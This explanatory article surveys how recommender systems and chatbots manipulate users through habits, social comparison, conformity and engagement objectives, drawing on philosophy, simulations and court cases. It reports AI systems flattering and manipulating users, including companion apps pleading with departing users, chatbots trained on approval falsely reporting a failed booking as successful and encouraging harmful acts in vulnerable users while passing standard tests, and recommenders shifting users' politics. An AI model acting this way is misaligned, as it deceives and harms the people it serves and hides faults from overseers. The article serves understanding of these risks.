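# Manipulation of users by AI systems through habits, social comparison and group behaviour

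## What is manipulation, and which regularities of behaviour does it use?

Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, usually without their noticing, to serve someone else's ends. Concern about manipulation by AI systems centres on recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees on platforms such as Instagram, YouTube or TikTok, and on chatbots, which hold conversations. Many of the companies that run these systems earn more when users stay longer. Both kinds of system can learn behavioural regularities from how users respond. These are patterns in how people act that are stable enough to predict, such as repeating whatever recently brought a reward. The same pattern can work for the user, as when an exercise app reminds someone to go for a run, or against them, as when a feed keeps someone awake until three in the morning.

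Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, one sold as a friend, partner or confidant, that it is time to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collects popular apps' replies to such farewells. One app replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Another reply was, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user can still close the app, but neither reply gives much of a reason to stay, and the company behind the app profits if the user stays.

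### Persuasion, coercion, deception

Rational persuasion offers reasons that the other person can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent. A chatbot that reminded a departing user of a task the user had asked for help with would pass this test. Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact but removes acceptable options until only one is left, so that giving in is the rational choice. An app that threatened to erase months of saved conversations would come close to coercion.

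Most writers on the subject treat deception, which creates a false belief, as one form of manipulation. Manipulation is the wider category because true statements can manipulate too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to keep a traveller from flying.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of online manipulation. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by targeting that person's vulnerabilities. The influence is hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone shares as well as one individual's fears or debts. On this account, some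 nudges (deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose) are manipulative and others are not. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it prompts people to think. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level plausibly does manipulate its customers, although the paper allows that the benefit may justify it.

A chatbot's plea when the user says goodbye plays on a vulnerability, either curiosity or reluctance to be rude. Whether the plea is also hidden depends on what has to be out of sight. "Please don't leave" is an open request, but the user does not see why it appeared at that moment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, separates a system's stated purpose, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as retaining the customer. On that reading, the plea is covert.

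### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues distinguish four properties that existing definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with all four and do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In the farewell case, the companies have a clear incentive, because companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Whether the system has one too depends on details of training that outsiders rarely know. A model that was never rewarded for longer sessions could still have learned to say "please don't leave" from novels in its training data. A system may also have an incentive to influence people but never act on it because it lacks the data or ability.

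Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if observers can best understand its behaviour as the product of planning or reasoning about some objective. This definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. A single plea does not show whether a system has intent. If the system dropped one kind of plea when users stopped responding and switched to another that worked, planning would be the better explanation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation without it would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once, at random, while exploring.

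Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The farewell does not fit this division neatly. A user might recognise that the plea is meant to keep her there, resent it, and still stay five minutes so as not to seem unkind. She has not accepted the influence, but it would be odd to say she was coerced when the exit button was in plain view.

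The usual test for harm compares how a person fares with how they would have fared without the system's action. This requires choosing a baseline and deciding which changes are bad, and for beliefs or tastes those choices are seldom neutral. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which manipulation always does because it subverts a person's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which follows only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. If a system manipulates someone into a minute of unwanted chat, for example, it does process harm and perhaps nothing worse.

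### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one of his cases, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another, an online marketing expert nearing thirty starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reached her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

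Besides giving examples, Klenk objects to the consequences of requiring manipulation to be hidden. Under that requirement, the same act stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether it is manipulation then depends on the victim's alertness, which can suggest that victims who fail to notice are partly at fault. The requirement also favours the convenient policy of educating users and leaving the manipulators alone.

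Susser and colleagues anticipated part of this. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert influence, and they argue that once we know about an influence, it becomes an ordinary part of our deliberation. This seems right for some influences but doubtful for others, since advertisements still influence the marketing expert however much she takes them into account.

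Klenk proposes replacing covertness with a condition about the manipulator. Someone manipulates if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons to do so. He first called this carelessness but dropped the word, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because readers pictured someone lazy when the typical manipulator plans with care. The condition fits engagement-driven software fairly well, because a system tuned only to lengthen sessions scores the same whether the user stayed for a good reason or for none. It also counts parents who steer small children, and officials who choose a default for the public's good, as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

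Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, notes that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation even though they are hard to miss. It adds that some philosophers doubt whether any set of conditions could capture every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position, describing influence without a person's "full awareness or understanding". The definition at the start includes "usually" because hiding an influence generally makes it harder to resist, but there are strong objections to making secrecy a strict requirement.

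Researchers also disagree about how manipulation harms people. Susser and colleagues argue that its deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* counters that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it.

### The regularities

Habit is the tendency to repeat an action in a familiar setting with less and less regard for the outcome. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* fitted a learning model to the timing of people's posts and found that frequent posters relied more on their own past pattern than on recent rewards. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* proposes that boredom, waiting in a queue or bedtime may come to trigger viewing on their own, though direct evidence for this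 is still limited. Unpredictable rewards are especially effective at sustaining a behaviour, and it is well established that likes and messages arrive irregularly. *Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies for Social Media Addiction* claims that platforms use a "variable ratio" schedule, in which rewards come after a varying number of actions, as on a slot machine. Deliberate calibration of this kind has not been established, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement such a schedule.

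Social comparison means judging oneself by how others appear to be doing. Platforms make it easy by displaying counts of likes and followers, and by showing mostly what others chose to display. A manipulator can use the resulting discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of familiar tactics includes making someone feel bad about themselves and then presenting the choice the manipulator wants as relief. The timing of such an appeal may matter too. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them.

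Conformity is changing one's opinion or action towards what others appear to think or do. The classic demonstration is Solomon Asch's experiment of the 1950s, which *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated with 210 people in Bern. Each participant sat among five confederates of the experimenters and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. When the confederates agreed on a wrong answer, participants gave a wrong answer 33% of the time. Payment for accuracy reduced this to 25%, so indifference to a trivial task cannot explain all of the conformity. On political questions the rate of conformity was 38%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of answers under pressure in Asch's original data were independent, although roughly three-quarters of the participants conformed at least once.

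People also follow the norms of conversation: they answer questions, return favours and confidences, and don't walk off in the middle of an exchange. They extend some of this courtesy to machines. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which users kept writing after a manipulative reply to their goodbye. They classed 43% of the users as polite, and 75% had restated that they were leaving. One offered to come back after eight in the evening. These shares are inflated because the sample excludes anyone who closed the window without replying.

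The phrase "fear of missing out" often covers two motives without distinguishing them. One is dread of social exclusion, of being ignored or dropped by a group. Peer pressure works through this dread when it involves hints that friends will disapprove. The other motive is curiosity about something just out of reach. De Freitas and colleagues classify the "one more thing" reply as fear of missing out, but their questionnaire detected curiosity. Their result therefore provides little evidence of how strongly the threat of exclusion moves people.

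### Three kinds of system and what they observe

A recommender system has the longest memory. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes its work in four stages. It removes items that break the platform's rules, narrows perhaps millions of remaining items to about 500 candidates, scores each candidate for this particular user, and finally rearranges the list, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. A simplified scoring rule, which Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, looks like this:

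V = P(like) + 3P(comment) + 10P(share) + 4T − 6P(fake account) − 7P(low-quality news) − 10P(clickbait)

Here P is the estimated probability of each event and T is the expected viewing time. The positive terms are predictions of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. An engagement objective is a score built from these predictions that a system is trained or tuned to raise. The weights strongly affect which post scores higher. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share. These terms add up to 0.46. A second post with chances of 10%, 15% and 5% gets 1.05. If all else is equal, the second post, which is more likely to draw replies, scores higher even though fewer people are likely to like it.

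The system bases its predictions on the user's age, location and language, on whom they follow, and above all on their past behaviour. It does not observe what the user thinks of that behaviour. Brown relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. A user's reflective preference, meaning what they want after thinking about it, may be to read one article and go to sleep, even though the system has recorded them watching forty videos.

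Chatbots observe what users write. A user may mention a divorce, a diagnosis or a political doubt, and the chatbot can use it in the next reply. Users may also say when they are about to leave, which someone scrolling through a feed never does. A persuasive chatbot is one set up to change a belief or a choice, or to keep the conversation going. There is no sharp line between persuasive chatbots and general assistants, because the same model can be either under different instructions.

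Engagement features are the smaller devices around the content, such as notifications, like counts and streaks that reward daily use. They collect comparatively little data, mainly when a user opens the app and which alerts bring the user back, but that is enough to learn when a prompt will work. *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* recommends much the same devices, including bedtime reminders and surprise rewards, to help patients keep up healthy routines. One app may combine all three kinds of system.

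### Measuring an effect

Heavy users of an app may differ from light users in many ways, so comparing the two groups reveals little about how the app affects people. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. The groups then differ systematically only in the treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to it. In one such experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a bot and say goodbye, after which each received one of six replies at random. Those who got a plain farewell stayed another 15.9 seconds on average, compared with 97.8 seconds for those who read "one more thing".

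Whether 82 seconds is a large difference depends on how much people vary, which is measured by the standard deviation, the usual spread across people. It was about 32 seconds in the plain group and 109 in the other, which combine to roughly 80. Dividing 82 by 80 gives an effect of 1.02 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology. The "I exist solely for you" reply had an effect of 0.38. These units allow comparison between studies that measure different things, but they can mislead. Nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that a minority stayed for minutes while many left quickly. It is also unclear from this figure whether the effect would last into a second week, or hold for people who had chosen the app themselves and were not being paid to use it.

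## How can a system learn to exploit people when nobody intends it?

A recommender system can exploit a weakness that nobody at the company has thought about. Engineers choose a measure of success and supply records of what people did, and training finds whatever raises the measure. If tired people tend to watch one more clip at midnight, the system can learn to offer it then, without having a concept of tiredness or being told to keep people awake.

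### From behaviour to ranking and back

The platform logs which items it shows each person and how that person responds. A model trained on millions of these records estimates how likely a given user is to like, comment on or share a given item. A scoring rule like the one in the previous section, V = P(like) + 3P(comment) + …, then combines the estimates into one score, in which the probability of a comment counts three times as much as that of a like.

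The platform puts the highest-scoring items at the top, people respond to what they see there, and their logged responses train the next version of the model, which then selects what people see. Lerman (2026) describes this loop in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Because the platform chose what people saw, the new data partly reflect its own earlier choices. A user who is shown mostly clips will mostly watch clips, and the next version will treat that record as evidence that the user prefers them.

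The probabilities come from data, but people at the company decide what the weights should reward. They can adjust the weights using A/B tests, randomised experiments that give some users a changed version of the product and compare their engagement with other users'. X, formerly Twitter, is unusual in having published weights. Social Media Today listed weights of 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes. If posts that make people angry get more replies, a high weight on replies will push those posts up the feed, even though none of these weights refers to anger. X released newer code in 2026, and its publisher, the AI company xAI, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

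Reading such code would not reveal which weaknesses a system has learned to use, because the model learns about people from records of their behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

Companies decide what to measure, and they may have several reasons for what they choose. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how YouTube switched its main target from clicks to viewing time around 2011 and 2012. One explanation is that targeting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while viewing time was a better sign that people found a video worth finishing. Another is that longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. Both may be true, and neither implies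 that anyone at YouTube wanted people to watch more than they meant to. Researchers still disagree about whether viewing time tracks satisfaction.

### Impulse and reflection

Viewing time can mislead a platform about what people want, because people don't always stop watching when they want to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem for a platform that is trying to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

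Suppose that after each item a user continues to the next with probability p. The user always sees the first item, sees the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the average number of items seen is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1−p). Suppose also that each item's value is what the user would think it was worth on reflection, minus the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

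A feed of short clips might have a probability p = 0.9 that the user continues after each clip, and a value to the user of −0.1 per clip. The user watches 10 clips on average, for a total value of −1. A feed of more substantial items might have p = 0.6 and a value of 1 per item, so the user views 2.5 items on average, for a total value of 2.5. An engagement objective that counts views scores the clips four times as high, although they leave the user worse off than not opening the app.

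A user who foresaw this loss would stay away, and the full model allows for that. It divides the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on with probability p, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective side still wants more after each item with probability q. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough and nothing after that, and every item costs it W, the value of the time. It also decides whether to visit at all, knowing what will probably happen. For a user who does visit, the averages are:

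items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part in which the user would rather have left. When q = 0, the number of items reduces to the 1/(1−p) of the simpler example. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results as the content becomes more moreish:

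| p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that could measure only the number of items would raise p to 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it raised p any further, the user would quit. The company would be baffled, because engagement had risen with every earlier change. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

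A session of the same length can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0 and the platform finds material that holds the user's considered interest for longer, raising q to 0.8, the user again views five items on average. The net value is 10, compared with 1 for the five-item session in the table. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart from session length alone.

Engagement is sometimes a reasonable target. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it has roughly equal value. Some content is both more tempting and more worthwhile, so engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. The two can diverge even when nothing is tempting, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed a single short video.

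The model treats the reflective side's judgement as what the person really wants, a reasonable but not neutral simplification. It also assumes that users can predict the average benefit of a visit. People who are too optimistic, or who open the app out of habit, could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, as in the example of the clips.

Lerman adds a reason to expect the error to favour impulse. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about what provokes people than about what they value. She calls the result "functional misalignment" because the system is working as designed. Her argument is theoretical and draws on earlier research, and she does not measure the size of the gap on any platform.

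Engagement can rise because people are dissatisfied. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society whose members either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, while a recommender suggests new neighbours. Engagement is the number of times members replace a neighbour. They look for a replacement only when their current neighbour cheats, so a rule that always recommended cheaters produced the most engagement, and one that always recommended cooperators produced the least. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left the society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation. The simulation's design largely guarantees the link between bad neighbours and engagement, but real services can have a similar structure. For instance, people who find a partner on a dating app tend to stop using it.

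### Planning ahead and changing the user

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform changes what it shows, but the user's wants stay the same. A system that plans over many steps can also score well by changing those wants. Such systems use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts from their own political side and 10% of posts from the other side. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show posts from the user's own side, for an expected 12 clicks over 30 posts. But suppose five posts from the other side would annoy the user enough to raise their click rate on their own side's posts to 60%. Showing those five first would bring an expected 0.5 clicks, and the remaining 25 posts would bring 15, for a total of 15.5. A system that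 maximizes clicks over the whole session will therefore choose the second plan, which hardens the user's politics. This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them.

A recommender can become more accurate either by predicting people better or by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a system can learn to do the second even when it is rewarded only for its next prediction. Such a short-sighted system normally behaves as though the incentive to change people did not exist, in which case the paper calls the incentive hidden. A change in the training procedure can cause the system to act on that incentive, even though the measure of success stays the same.

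Krueger and colleagues tested a procedure that trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Training rewarded each copy only for its current predictions. But a copy that happened to push its users towards predictable interests would later score well, and the selection step would duplicate it. In a simulated news service, users' interests drifted faster and further with this selection than without it. The extra drift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers also tried moving the copies between groups of users so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news service.

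The researchers assumed the drift, programming users to become more interested in any topic that the recommender put at the top. The experiment therefore shows that a training procedure can speed up a change in users, but it does not test whether news changes people in this way. Many companies do something similar by hand when they run several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures. If the trial is long enough, they may select a version because of how it changes users.

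Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that do plan ahead. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to increase later engagement. In their analysis, a recommendation can lead to reward directly, through a click, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinions and therefore their later clicks. A planning system can learn to use the indirect route if doing so increases its reward. They propose testing for this by comparing the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would make different recommendations, the original system is exploiting user tampering.

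They then trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user the posts that user liked. It used the same strategy with new users who were not part of its training.

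A crude alternative earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore brought little advantage, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. This is worrying because a system may tamper with users even when the gain is small. It also suggests that a company could sometimes prevent tampering with little loss of reward, and researchers have proposed doing so by penalizing systems for shifting users' preferences.

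Neither simulation can show that a deployed recommender does any of this. In both, the researchers wrote the rule by which content changes people, so the results depend on an effect whose real strength nobody has established. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they describe it as greatly simplified. They also chose a learning method that is certain to find the best strategy eventually, while the versions that companies use at scale have no such guarantee and might settle on something harmless. To detect tampering on a real platform, investigators would have to separate the recommender's influence from everything else that changes a person's opinions, and then estimate what the system would have shown if it had no influence. That would require experiments that outsiders can rarely run and internal records that they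 can rarely see.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots can learn to manipulate without planning far ahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on conversations in which the user wrote only one or two messages. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to favour the replies rated thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle.

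Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They rewarded it for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful with this training.

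Not everyone is likely to reward a therapist for such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users would. The background notes implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did so even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, because the majority would have rated the harmful replies poorly.

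This kind of targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original. The tests did not include the cues that set off the behaviour. An average over all users could also hide it, since 98% of them were getting good advice.

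The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the failed booking, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The second model was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

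The experiment had no real users, and the paper describes one of its four settings as unrealistic, the one in which users who took harmful advice went on to enjoy the result. The paper argues that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward a chatbot for harmful replies. Such a minority probably exists, given how often people welcome agreement. It is less clear how reliably a chatbot could identify those people from ordinary conversation, without a note about their character.

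One case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

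OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a feed's scoring rule shape its ranking. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it individually.

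Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it because of those results and later said this was "the wrong call".

The episode shows that training partly on user approval can go wrong in a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that a company can miss the problem when its figures look favourable. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment that separated them. OpenAI also did not report that the model singled out susceptible users, as the simulated therapist did. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the fault, because one of their measures was how often users gave a thumbs-up, and the new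 training had rewarded the model for getting those.

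## How well can machines predict people's choices and steer them?

The simulated recommenders and chatbots in the previous section worked on invented users, whose reactions the researchers had largely set in advance. To steer real people, a system needs to know something about how they react, and it can learn a good deal about that from records of their past choices.

### Predicting the next choice

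Psychologists often study learning with "bandit" tasks, named after slot machines, in which people choose repeatedly between a few options and see the reward after each choice. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, analysed the records of 965 people who each chose among four doors 150 times. Each door gave a reward of between 1 and 98 points, which drifted during the game, so the best door could change.

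They trained a neural network to predict each choice from the same person's previous four choices and the resulting rewards. It predicted 72.3% of choices correctly for people left out of the training data, compared with 25% for random guessing. A standard reward-learning model, in which people keep a running estimate of each door's value and favour the highest, predicted 68.2% correctly.

Some of that accuracy came from easy predictions. When one door was clearly the best, people kept choosing it, and every model predicted this. The network's advantage was greatest when the doors gave similar rewards and people were still exploring. A second network, given data on people's choices but not their rewards, also beat the reward-learning model, with 69.9% accuracy. This is probably because people follow routines, such as trying the doors in turn, regardless of the rewards they have just received.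 Participants earned no bonus for scoring well, which may have made such routines more common. Even so, the result suggests that a system can predict a habit without knowing what the person gets out of it.

Researchers have since used much larger models. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a large language model on written records of people's choices in many psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for those experiments. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about a thousand people at length and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model's answers matched people's real answers almost as closely as those people matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later, but it predicted their behaviour in economic games less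 well.

Predictions of life outcomes have been much less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave research teams years of data on thousands of American children and asked them to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best predictions were inaccurate and barely better than those from a simple model with four predictors.

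These results are compatible because a teenager's grades depend on years of events that no dataset records, while the next choice in a game depends heavily on the last few, in a setting that someone else designed. An engagement system mostly needs to predict choices of the second kind. Its mistakes also do little harm to the platform, because a poorly chosen clip loses it a few seconds and produces another data point.

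### Finding the vulnerable customer

A company might also predict who is vulnerable, or when. The 2017 Facebook documents on teenagers' moods are the best-known example, but a company's statement that it can detect a mood doesn't show how often it is right. Gambling offers better evidence, because operators record every bet and one former customer took an operator to court.

The customer, known in the proceedings as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company kept about 500 continually updated data points on each customer it tracked, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Some of its models estimated how likely a bingo player was to try side games. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes others that flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers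 to them. RTM received many emails offering bonuses and reminding him what he could win. His responses fed back into the models, in what the trial judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

The company's models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system for stopping marketing to people at risk, but it never rated his risk high enough to do so. The judge found that a man of his modest means could not have reached the system's financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Company witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm.

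A system can single out vulnerable people even if it has no category for vulnerability, because heavy, escalating spending raises a customer's predicted value whether the cause is wealth or compulsion. The UK's data regulator reprimanded the company in 2024 over advertising cookies, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

Using predictions to protect people is harder than using them to sell, because the same model could be accurate enough for marketing but look too unreliable for protection. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 customers have a gambling disorder, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 5% of everyone else. It flags 575 people, 495 of them by mistake. If a flag stops a customer's offers or prompts an awkward phone call, those mistakes lose the company revenue and goodwill, so it has a reason to set a high threshold for flagging.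 If a flag triggers a bonus offer, a mistake costs very little.

RTM won in the High Court in January 2025. The judge accepted that he had taken steps that indicated consent to tracking and marketing, but held that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions too much for the consent to count. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), on all five grounds that the company raised. The judges held that consent depends on what a person communicates and on the circumstances of the request, and that neither the person's state of mind nor whether the company knew of a gambling problem is relevant.

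The Court of Appeal also found no evidence that the company had used cookies to produce the direct marketing RTM complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from his transactions. None of the five grounds of appeal challenged the trial judge's account of how the company's models had classified him. The case must go back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly. The appeal judges suggested that the answer might depend on what a company knew or should have known about a customer's condition.

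A negligence claim against Betfair, which the High Court dismissed in November 2026, also concerned what an operator should know. The widow of Luke Ashton, a gambling addict who died by suicide, argued that Betfair had failed to identify and respond to his gambling. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, explains the judgment's guidance on when an operator has a duty to prevent psychiatric injury. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, reports lawyer Bethan Lloyd's view that the judgment mainly narrows when a court can hold that an operator knew of a customer's disorder. Lloyd is a partner at Wiggin, the firm that acted for Sky Betting in the RTM appeal. If she is right, negligence law gives operators less reason to search their records for signs of addiction.

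### Twenty-five rewards each

Nobody knows how RTM would have gambled without Sky Betting's profiling, so his case does not show how much it changed his behaviour. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested steering directly, with a target chosen in advance and a limit on what the system could do to reach it.

In their first task, a bandit task, participants chose between two squares on a screen in each of 100 trials. After each choice, they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The system, which the paper calls an adversary, had to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to decide before each choice whether each square would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

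Training an adversary on live participants would have taken far too long, so the researchers first built a stand-in. They fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, by minimising

L = −Σ log π(aₜ)

where aₜ is the choice a person actually made on trial t, π(aₜ) is the probability that the network had given to that choice, and the sum runs over all people and trials. A choice to which the network had given a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the total, while one given 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes are costly. The result was a model of how people react to wins and losses. It was tiny by current standards: Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, list ten internal units for it.

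They then trained the adversary against the stand-in by reinforcement learning, giving it a point each time the stand-in chose the target. Its problem was to

maximise the expected value of Σ 1(aₜ = target)

subject to Σ rₜ(target) = 25 and Σ rₜ(other) = 25

Here 1(aₜ = target) equals 1 if the choice on trial t is the target and 0 otherwise, and rₜ is 1 if the adversary assigns a reward to that square on that trial. To enforce the limit, the software stopped assigning rewards to a square once it had used up its 25, and assigned it a reward on every remaining trial if it had as many rewards left as there were trials.

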